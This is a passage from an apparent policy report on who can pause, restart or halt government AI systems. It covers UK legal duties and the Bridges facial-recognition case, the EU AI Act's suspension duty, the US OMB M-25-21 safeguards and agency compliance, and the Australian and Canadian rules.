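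The council also needs legal advice, because the law governing the service may limit when officials can reopen a decision or recover money paid by mistake. It should contact the people affected quickly, since their time to appeal may already be running out.

Ending a system permanently can destroy the evidence for this review. GSA's March draft required suppliers to delete all government data when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's standard, agencies that retire an agent should remove or repurpose its memory and logs. An SRO who stops a faulty system should therefore obtain copies of the logs before anyone closes the contract or shuts down the agent.

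### What to require before a restart

The new tests and SRO sign-off that CDDO requires in the higher risk tiers apply when a supplier has changed the model. After other faults, an SRO could reasonably ask for the following:

| Evidence | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| The cause of the fault, and proof that the fix removes it | The principal technologist, with the supplier's records |
| New results on the standard tests, the cases that failed and each affected group | Testers who did not build the fix |
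| An updated DPIA, if the fix changes how the system uses personal data | The service owner, with the data protection officer's advice |
| A working off switch and a fallback that staff can still operate | The service owner |
| A plan for reviewing past decisions | The service owner, with lawyers |

The team can gather some of this evidence during the pause. Caseworkers are already sorting claims by hand, so the team can run the repaired tool on the same claims, without acting on its results, and compare them with the caseworkers' results. In the benefits example, this would produce 2,000 comparisons a week, about 500 of them from group B, for which the tool had been less accurate. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so an experienced colleague should settle the disagreements. The team cannot use this method if it paused the tool because the processing was unlawful or insecure, since the tool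 would still be processing the same data.

The system can then return in stages. For new versions in the second-highest tier, CDDO recommends starting with 5% of cases, then moving to 25% and then 100%, with an off switch ready throughout. At 2,000 claims a week, the 5% stage covers 100 claims a week, enough to reveal a breakdown but too few to compare groups, so the comparison with caseworkers should come first. The UK Government also wants users to be able to report problems and prompt a human review, which is especially useful in the first weeks after a restart.

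The pressure to accept weaker evidence will grow with the backlog. The SRO can resist it more easily if the order to pause lists the conditions for restarting and sets a date for deciding what to do if the team has not met them. For the council, that date should fall well before week 7, while there is still time to bring in more officers or choose a different system.

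## Laws, regulators and courts that can force a stop

Some conditions for launching or restarting an AI system are legal duties. These duties fall on the organisation rather than the SRO, so an SRO who ignores one exposes the organisation to a regulator's order or a court case.

| Requirement | Is it a legal duty? | What would put the body in breach |
|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Yes, for high-risk processing of personal data | Starting without one, or relying on one that misjudges the risks |
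| Consulting the ICO | Yes, if a high risk remains despite safeguards | Starting before the consultation |
| Equality duty | Yes, for public bodies in Great Britain | Failing to make reasonable enquiries about discrimination |
| Safeguards for automated decisions | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Giving people no way to contest a decision or reach a human |
| Named SRO, risk tier, decision log | No | Nothing in law, though the body may break its own rules |

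### When the SRO cannot accept a risk

If a DPIA shows that a high risk to people would remain after all the planned safeguards, data protection law requires the organisation to consult the ICO before it starts processing. An SRO can choose to accept a serious risk in ordinary project management, but accepting a high residual risk on a DPIA does not allow the system to go live without that consultation.

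The ICO normally has eight weeks to give written advice and can take another six in complex cases. This could delay a restart as well as a launch. The council in the backlog example would miss its first deadline 15 weeks after pausing its tool. If the repaired tool used personal data in a new way that left a high risk, consulting the ICO could alone take up to 14 of those weeks.

### Automated decisions since February 2026

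The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK rules on decisions that a computer makes alone. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Previously, organisations could make such decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only under a contract, with legal authority or with the person's explicit consent. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) expected the new rules to allow automated decisions in many more circumstances, provided that organisations tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene.

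The stricter restriction still applies to significant decisions that rely even partly on special category data, as the employment law firm Littler explains. These data include information about health, ethnicity and religion. A council could therefore have more freedom to automate decisions based on income than the DWP has to automate disability benefit decisions, which depend on medical evidence.

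A system can also come under these rules without any change to its software. Suppose caseworkers are meant to review every refusal that a benefits tool recommends, but under pressure they start approving each one within seconds. Their involvement may no longer be meaningful. If so, the department is making automated decisions, perhaps without the required safeguards. An SRO who sees staff overriding the tool less and less often should ask for legal advice as well as an accuracy check.

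### How the ICO can order processing to stop

The Information Commissioner can issue an enforcement notice that requires an organisation to change how it processes personal data or bans the processing. The organisation can appeal to a tribunal and normally does not have to comply until the appeal is over. In urgent cases the notice can take effect after 24 hours. An organisation that ignores a notice can face a large fine. The 2025 Act transfers the Commissioner's functions to a new Information Commission. It also gave the regulator wider enforcement powers, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*.

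HMRC received such a notice in May 2019. Since 2017 it had asked helpline callers to record a phrase so that software could recognise their voices, but it had not obtained valid consent from most of them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in 2018. The Commissioner ordered HMRC to delete the voice records of everyone who had not given explicit consent, and HMRC agreed to delete about five million. The order came more than two years after launch and did not close the service, which HMRC kept running for callers who had consented.

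### What South Wales Police failed to do

Courts can also find that a public body is using AI unlawfully. The best-known British example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

South Wales Police was testing live facial recognition. Cameras filmed people in public, and software compared their faces with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a close enough match, an operator compared the two images and could alert officers nearby. The software immediately deleted the facial data of everyone else. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police.

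Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the system's continuing use and two earlier deployments, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He lost in the Divisional Court in September 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal in August 2020.

Any interference with the right to private life must have a clear enough legal basis. The force's policies left too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where officers could use the cameras. One document allowed the force to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. For limits on location, the force could point only to a description of the wide range of events where it had already used the system.

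The policies said that a "Silver Commander", an officer of a certain rank, should normally decide on a deployment. The judges did not think this was enough, because the policies still left the location to individual officers' discretion. A public body that appoints a senior person to decide when to use an AI system may therefore still be acting unlawfully if its rules set no limits on that decision.

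The force had completed a DPIA that discussed privacy in some detail. But the DPIA assumed that the system would comply with the right to private life if officers used it as described. This assumption was wrong because the policies left officers too much discretion, so the force had not properly assessed the risks or how to deal with them. An SRO can check the file to see whether a DPIA exists, but may need a lawyer to judge whether it meets the legal standard.

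**South Wales Police did not properly check for bias.** The equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. They must do this before adopting a policy and for as long as they use it, and they cannot delegate the duty. The force had assessed the system's effect on equality in April 2017 but had never established whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. None of its three arguments persuaded the judges.

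The force argued first that people checked every match before officers approached anyone. The judges replied that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, and that checking individual matches did not show whether the force's software was biased.

Its second argument came from a police constable who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the false alerts involved people he classed as "white north European". But he did not know the ethnicity of everyone the cameras had scanned, because the system had deleted that data, so nobody could calculate the false alert rate for each group. About three false alerts involved people from other groups. If those groups made up 5% of the people scanned, their false alert rate was less than a third of the rate for white people. If they made up 0.5%, it was about three times the rate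 for white people.

The deletion was an important privacy safeguard, so the force could not simply keep everyone's data. It could have tested the software on a separate set of faces whose identity, sex and ethnicity were known.

The third argument relied on the manufacturer, whose witness said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide mix of ethnicities. The company would not release the details, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal accepted that the refusal might be understandable but held that it did not relieve the force of its own duty. The force had obtained the statement only because Bridges was suing. Before it signs a contract, a public body that buys AI should therefore get the right to test for bias or to have an independent expert do so.

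The force broke the equality duty by failing to find out whether the software was biased. The judges did not find that it was, but the duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision. It requires only reasonable steps. Running a trial did not excuse the force, and the judges suggested that getting the relevant information might be even more important before or during one.

### What the judgment did not halt

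Bridges lost on his other two grounds. The judges rejected his argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, describing the effect on him as negligible. They also declined to rule on a separate data protection policy, which the force had since revised.

The court granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. Both sides agreed that nothing more was necessary, so the judges did not have to decide whether to ban the system. In other cases, courts can quash a decision, prohibit an activity or order a temporary halt while they consider a claim.

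The declaration still had a practical effect, because the police force risked another claim, which it would probably have lost, if it carried on under the same policies. But the declaration did not outlaw facial recognition. The force could resume using it after writing clearer rules and testing the software, and by May 2023 it was using live facial recognition in Cardiff again.

For an SRO, the judgment is more useful as a warning than as a way to stop a system. An SRO who can only recommend a pause could cite it in a note telling the programme board that nobody has checked whether the tool discriminates, and that a court has ruled that running a trial does not excuse this. The accounting officer would then have to consider whether further spending on the tool was lawful.

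### The European Union's duty to suspend

The European Union's AI Act goes further than UK law by requiring organisations to suspend a risky system themselves. This requirement applies to public bodies in the EU that use "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for deciding who gets public benefits, assessing students or helping the police. A tool that only summarises meetings would usually not count as high-risk.

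The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation using it, which the Act calls the deployer. The supplier must design the system so that people can ignore or reverse its results and halt it safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). A public body would not meet this requirement if it gave the job to a junior analyst who could see the errors but had no permission to act on them.

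Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable for its purpose. They must also tell, without undue delay, the supplier and the national market surveillance authority, which is the regulator for this part of the Act.

The words "reason to consider" and "may" set a low standard of proof. If an EU agency's benefits tool showed the eight-point gap between groups described earlier, the agency could not refuse to act just because the sample was too small to be conclusive. It would still have to judge whether the gap threatened fundamental rights seriously enough to trigger the duty.

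The duty to suspend under Article 26 covers risks that arise when staff follow the supplier's instructions, but it does not clearly apply when staff ignore those instructions. In that case, the deployer is already in breach and must correct how it uses the system. Article 26 also does not specify what a deployer must show before restarting a system.

Two other rules can stop a system even if it works well. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system if they find that it has not been registered in the EU's database as required. Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime must request authorisation within 48 hours from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to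 that use. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it for most of the purposes the Act lists, including benefits and policing. The assessment must cover what they will do if a risk materialises and who will be in charge. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an accountability structure. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies can refer to their DPIA instead of repeating its material.

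### When the EU duties apply

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as benefits, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
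| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An older system is one that was already on the market or in use when the duties began for its category. A benefits agency could launch a system in November 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply. If the system's design changes significantly after the duties begin, they apply without the delay to 2030. Until these dates, an EU public body has no duty under the AI Act to suspend a high-risk system, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The Act's bans on certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

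The EU AI Act's duties on deployers apply mainly to organisations in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A UK council does not take on these duties just by buying the same software as a council in France, but it may still benefit if suppliers build one product with a stop button for both markets.

### Faster officials and more independent regulators

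| Who can force a halt | Speed | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO or service owner | Minutes to days, if they have the authority | Live results, logs and staff reports | Low, because they answer for the service |
| ICO | As little as 24 hours after an urgent notice, but investigations can take months | What complainants report and what it can compel the body to disclose | High |
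| UK courts | Often months or years, though temporary orders can come sooner | Evidence from the two sides | High |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Depends on when they learn of the risk | Reports from deployers and suppliers, plus their own investigations | High, if the state gives them enough freedom and staff |

Only someone inside the organisation can be relied on to stop a deployment on the day a fault appears. Courts can take far longer. Bridges filed his claim in October 2018 and waited 22 months for the final judgment. In that time, a benefits tool that sorts 2,000 claims a week would sort about 190,000.

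Outsiders also depend on someone noticing a problem. Bridges could see the police van, but a claimant whose case an AI tool has put at the bottom of a list sees only a delay. Even Bridges could not prove that the system had scanned him, because the police had no way of checking. The force accepted his account for practical reasons. Another public body might not, so a lack of records could protect an unlawful system from challenge.

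Regulators and judges have the advantage of not answering for the system's savings or launch date. In the Bridges case, people inside the force had reviewed the system and seen no problem with bias. Only an outside challenge established that they lacked the data to reach that conclusion.

### No law requires a single named official

Neither the UK duties described here nor the AI Act requires public bodies to give one named senior official the power to halt an AI system. In the UK, those duties belong to the organisation, and the data protection officer that public bodies must appoint has no general power to switch systems off.

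The AI Act refers to "natural persons", meaning people rather than organisations, and lets deployers organise oversight as they choose. An agency could give the authority to an SRO, a service owner or a team on rotating shifts. For some systems that identify people from a distance, the Act requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

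A chief constable in England and Wales, such as the defendant in the Bridges case, is the closest to a single official with this legal responsibility. But the responsibility comes from how the law organises policing, so it would be the same if the force had bought a faulty radio system.

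## How the United States, Australia and Canada assign the power to stop

Since 3 April 2026, US federal agencies have had to switch off any high-impact AI that lacks minimum safeguards. Most British guidance leaves the decision to halt a system to an official, so the American deadline is a useful test of what agencies do when halting is compulsory. Some agencies complied, and a few took systems out of use. Others missed the deadline or decided that their AI was not high-impact.

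The rule comes from a 2025 memorandum by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies' spending and management. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant tool would need another law to sue the agency. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the safeguards.

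### Which AI is high-impact

AI is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that have a significant, material, binding or legal effect on people's rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights, health, and access to housing, jobs or government services. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants.

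An official can override the presumption by deciding that a listed use does not meet the definition, but must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) in writing. The CAIO can reverse the decision at any time.

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the memo replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 (2024) and kept its chief AI officers, waivers and duty to stop non-compliant uses, but narrowed the test, which had covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The memo also dropped an explicit requirement to compare performance across demographic groups, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

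### Seven safeguards and the duty to discontinue

| Safeguard | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before launch in a way that reflects real use |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights |
| Monitoring | Look for falling performance, security problems and breaches of rights |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the AI's output and act on it |
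| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This can be a pause or a stop. The agency may restart the AI once it complies, but must give up the use altogether if proper mitigation is impossible. The duty applies to the AI function rather than the whole information system, so an agency could remove an AI ranking from its case software and keep the software.

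A missing safeguard is much easier to establish than poor performance. Agencies must also have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but OMB sets no figures for that level, whereas CDDO sets minimum accuracy levels. An agency therefore has to switch off an accurate tool that has no impact assessment, but could keep using a mediocre one if it had completed all seven safeguards and an official had accepted the risk.

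### Who accepts the risk and who can order a halt

The official who accepts the risk signs the impact assessment, but must first receive comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system. OMB wants agencies to give this job to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose someone accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. This official is the closest American equivalent of an SRO, although the role covers one AI use rather than a project and has no minimum rank.

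The memo requires the agency to turn off a non-compliant system and makes the CAIO responsible for overseeing compliance, but it does not specify who gives the order. In a large agency the CAIO must be a senior executive, but can also hold another post, such as chief information officer.

The CAIO can indirectly force a halt by declaring that a use is high-impact after all, or by refusing or revoking a waiver. In both cases, the agency must discontinue the use if a safeguard is missing. To stop a fully compliant system, the CAIO would have to persuade the official who runs it or go to the head of the agency. The CAIO must also promote AI adoption, and so has a reason not to use these powers.

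The deputy head of a large agency, or someone of equivalent rank, chairs its AI governance board, with the CAIO as vice-chair. The board coordinates AI policy, but the memo does not give it an explicit veto over individual systems.

### How a non-compliant system can stay on

A CAIO can waive a safeguard for a particular system after assessing that system's risks in context. The CAIO must conclude in writing that meeting the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, an agency might argue that switching off a medical alarm until staff finished the paperwork would endanger more patients than leaving it on.

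The CAIO cannot delegate this power, must confirm every year that each waiver is still valid, and must tell OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies had to publish a summary of every active waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. If a use is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have a waiver and how many safeguards it has waived for each.

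Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the CAIO has certified them. Agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.

These are not the only ways to avoid the requirements, and they differ in how much an agency has to disclose.

| Route | Who decides | What happens to the safeguards | What the public can see |
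|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The CAIO in person | The agency can skip those the CAIO waives | A summary and a justification |
| Pilot | The CAIO certifies it | They apply only where practicable | An entry marked as a pilot, with no required risk information |
| Not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the CAIO | None apply | An entry with the new label, sometimes with reasons |
| Retirement | The agency | None are needed, because the AI is off | An entry in the next annual inventory, which can then disappear |

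The memo requires agencies to publish a summary of every waiver and every decision that a listed use is not high-impact. But the later guidance sets a publication deadline only for waivers, and its list of inventory fields doesn't include the reasons for a label. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has an incentive to relabel a system instead of asking for a waiver. Relabeling also removes all seven safeguards at once.

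### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, cannot be combined into a single compliance rate because agencies answered in different ways and some did not answer.

| Result | Agencies | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had complied and reported all safeguards | Labor, Veterans Affairs | Labor had one high-impact use; Veterans Affairs had 90 in operation |
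| Left safeguards incomplete or unreported | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | NASA had not finished an independent review; State gave no appeal process for two uses |
| Removed the high-impact label | Energy, EPA | Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants |
| Reported no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | No safeguards required |
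| Gave no answer and no updated inventory | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Their position at the deadline was unclear |

The Department of Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the rule made agencies act. It filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor said it had "paused or discontinued" every use that did not meet the requirements, but did not say how many there were.

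Some agencies seem to have treated the deadline as a target. The EPA was still operating one high-impact use that did not meet every requirement. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed monitoring as still in progress. Under the memo, an agency should have turned off a live system in either position unless its CAIO had waived the missing safeguards.

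M-24-10 originally set a deadline of 1 December 2024 but allowed extensions, and the federal government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* explains that the inventories showed which agencies had received them. M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions, so an agency that needed another month had to obtain a waiver or switch the system off. The memo sets no penalty for an agency that does neither. OMB can ask agencies to report on their safeguards, but the memo does not describe what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory.

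Lack of time is a weak excuse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a better excuse than most, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days, but it had also known the deadline for a year.

### What the government-wide figures show

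The consolidated inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 AI uses, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses across 41 agencies, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024 agencies had classed 351 uses, or 16.5%, as affecting rights or safety. The share fell partly because agencies reported their other AI uses better. NASA's list, for example, grew from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development.

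In the 2025 inventory, which agencies began publishing in January 2026, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The inventory does not show how many of these gaps agencies closed around the deadline. A blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, since an agency may have tested a tool and not recorded the test. But officials cannot rely on a safeguard they have no record of when they decide whether a system must be turned off.

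Agencies had retired a little over 300 uses, about 9% of all those listed. This is not a count of forced halts, because agencies also retire tools that are obsolete, expensive or unpopular. The consolidated inventory also came out in the same month as the deadline, too soon to capture much of its effect.

Waivers were rare. When about 20 agencies published compliance plans in 2025, most described a process for granting waivers, but none confirmed having granted one, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. By April 2026, FedScoop had found a waiver in use at the Department of Energy, where the CAIO had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The tool did not need the review, because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

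Because so many records were incomplete, the shortage of waivers is more likely to mean that agencies took the easier routes or carried on without any formal exception than that nearly all high-impact uses complied.

### Homeland Security after the deadline

DHS was the hardest test of the rule, because its immigration agencies use AI to help decide whom to question or detain. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since May 2025 to compare people's faces or fingerprints with government records. In January ICE still had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, and the app had no adequate fail-safe or way for people to appeal.

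DHS did not publish an updated inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* explains that the new version filled in most of the missing risk information. For Mobile Fortify, ICE now said it had set up "sufficient monitoring protocols", but it published no results from them, according to EconoTimes. ICE also said it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

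The July inventory does not show whether ICE obeyed the rule. ICE may have completed the safeguards by 3 April and been slow to publish them, or it may have spent weeks using an app it was required to switch off. An agency could remove this doubt by recording the date it completed each safeguard, but OMB's inventory has no field for that date.

Several other systems changed status. ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates, which had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its risk information without giving a reason. Pilots do not have to meet the safeguards, so the change could have brought the tool into line with the rule without altering how officers used it. ICE could also have cut the tool back to a small trial, but the public inventory does not show which happened.

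ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, in use since 2019, scored people on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The other, which screened job applicants' résumés, had been in use only since January. DHS did not explain either decision, so there is no way to tell whether the deadline caused them.

### Relabelling AI as not high-impact

FedScoop reported that the consolidated inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed were high-impact but later determined were not. DHS alone listed 46 such uses in its January inventory, nearly as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact.

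Some of these decisions are reasonable. Energy's two Copilot products are general office assistants, and a tool that drafts emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. DHS made a change in the other direction in July, when it raised Answer Engine, an airport screening tool, to high-impact. It published information about the tool's safeguards, although it treated an appeal process as "not applicable".

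Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained such a label for the first time. So agencies did not remove the label from most of their riskiest AI. But the 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and in more than half of the cases the reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The comparison also does not cover new tools that agencies label as low-risk from the start.

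ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, was one of those. It was new to the DHS inventory in January 2026, and ICE uses it to extract addresses from police records and warrants. DHS decided that it was not high-impact because it only produces addresses, which officers check before they act. That describes the software fairly, but an address can determine whose door officers knock on. If the tool picks an old address and officers rush the check, they could act against the wrong family.

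CBP's treatment of an identity app for travellers is harder to defend. CBP removed the high-impact label without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". DHS did give a reason for relabelling a database of visa applicants, which it described as an advanced search function.

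### Does human review make AI less than a principal basis?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, adopted a broad version of the agencies' reasoning in August 2026. Its memo advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM argued that if an official independently reviews the data, examines the reasoning and adopts the result, the justification for the decision comes from the official's own review.

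The argument has some support in M-25-21, which recognises that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. OPM was also careful not to claim that human oversight alone exempts a tool. OMB had stated that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

Independent review removes much of the benefit of using the AI. Suppose a tool scores 500 applicants and an official reads only the top 50 applications. The official may have judged those 50 independently, but nobody has reviewed the other 450, so the score in effect decided their outcome. At ten minutes each, reading all 500 would take about 83 hours instead of eight. An agency that read them all would satisfy OPM's reasoning but save hardly any time.

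Staff cuts make thorough review less likely. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If other agencies are in the same position, a label that depends on careful human review could be wrong soon after an official approves it. Froude (2026) goes further in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, arguing that DHS's reliance on human review rests on a fallacy.

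Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, suggested to FedScoop that the test should be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be much easier to apply and would catch tools like ELITE, but it would also cover many harmless ones, including a search engine that a caseworker uses to find a form. A better compromise might be to keep the current definition but require evidence for any claim about human review, such as how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the AI. The CAIO could then restore the high-impact label if reviewers began to approve everything.

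### What auditors found

Auditors have found problems with the inventories on which the rule depends. A DHS inspector general's audit found 66 AI uses that the department had left out of its public inventory without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that DHS had filled in the required fields in its January inventory, but that finding did not cover whether the tools worked.

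In May, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its AI uses. The SBA is one of the agencies that reported no high-impact AI, and this finding makes its report weaker evidence that it has none. An agency also cannot reliably switch off a non-compliant use it has not listed.

The Department of Defense is a larger gap, because it does not have to publish an inventory of individual uses. Its officials told GAO that it had 378 uses by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October report on the department. GAO recommended that the department's chief digital and AI officer clarify roles in the forum that discusses problems with responsible AI, and address a shortage of suitable staff.

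More complete inventories would still give outsiders little information about how well systems work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### A waiver for prohibited uses

DHS has since given its CAIO a much wider power to make exceptions. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the CAIO can waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI, such as improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of people. Bowman told FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that a rule with a built-in way to turn it off is not a rule. He objected that the CAIO can grant a waiver without telling Congress or the public and without a separate check by the department's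 privacy and civil rights staff, and that the waiver never has to expire.

Waivers must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so the CAIO should still have to follow M-25-21, including its rules on annual review and publication, when waiving one of its seven safeguards. Those rules do not clearly apply to waivers of bans that DHS wrote for itself. The CAIO could therefore have to publish a decision to skip an independent review, but not a decision to allow a use that the department prohibits.

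### Australia names an owner for each use

Australia has moved from making officials accountable for AI policy to making them accountable for particular systems. The first version of its policy on responsible AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, required agencies to appoint accountable officials, who put the policy into practice, reported new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency and acted as contact points. The accompanying standard did not make them responsible for their agency's individual AI uses, though an agency could add that duty.

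So if a tool for sorting benefit claims started making serious mistakes, the accountable official would have to answer for whether the agency had followed the policy, but not necessarily for the tool. The second version, in force since December 2025, requires a named owner for each AI use within its scope. This owner is closer to a British SRO, with the advantage that the role is tied to the AI use and so does not end when a project closes.

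The Australian government also told agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers by July 2026. These officers lead AI adoption across an agency, while the accountable officials handle compliance and the owners answer for individual uses. One person may hold more than one of these roles.

The authority to halt a system comes from the head of the agency and passes down through its internal delegations, much as a British SRO's comes from the accounting officer, so naming an owner does not settle who holds it. An owner who also manages the service can probably switch off a faulty tool as part of the job, but one in a policy team may have to ask the service manager, the chief information officer or the agency head. Agencies could avoid the confusion by recording next to each owner's name whether that person can order a pause alone.

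### Canada ties approval to the level of harm

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, focuses on who may approve the launch of a system. It covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a permit or a benefit. It does not cover a tool that only summarises meetings.

Before launch, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person chosen by the department's head, must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decisions it affects. The score puts the system in one of four levels.

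| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Approval under the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversed | No special approval |
| II | Moderate and short-term | No special approval |
| III | High and difficult to reverse | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In Canada, the harm a system could do therefore determines how senior the decision-maker must be, whereas the class of a British SRO depends mostly on cost. Even a cheap model could need the deputy head's approval. At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision in each case, and the department needs a contingency plan for when the system is unavailable. Following these rules should make the system easier to switch off.

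The questionnaire shares a weakness with the American label, because the department scores its own system and may prefer a low result. But Canadian departments must publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can challenge the answers.

The directive is less useful once a system is live. Under the Treasury Board's general compliance framework, non-compliance can have consequences for the department and for individual officials, from extra reporting or training to the loss of delegated authority, but none of these automatically turns the system off. A deputy head who approved a level III system could presumably withdraw that approval, but someone closer to the service still needs the authority to pause it in an emergency.

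| Country | Who holds the power | Over what | Is a halt mandatory? | Are exceptions published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The agency; the CAIO controls waivers and can restore the high-impact label | High-impact AI | Yes, if a safeguard is missing and the CAIO has not waived it | Waivers in summary; reasons for relabelling only sometimes |
| Australia | Whoever the agency's internal delegations name, which may not be the use's owner | AI uses within the policy's scope | Not automatically | No equivalent list of waivers |
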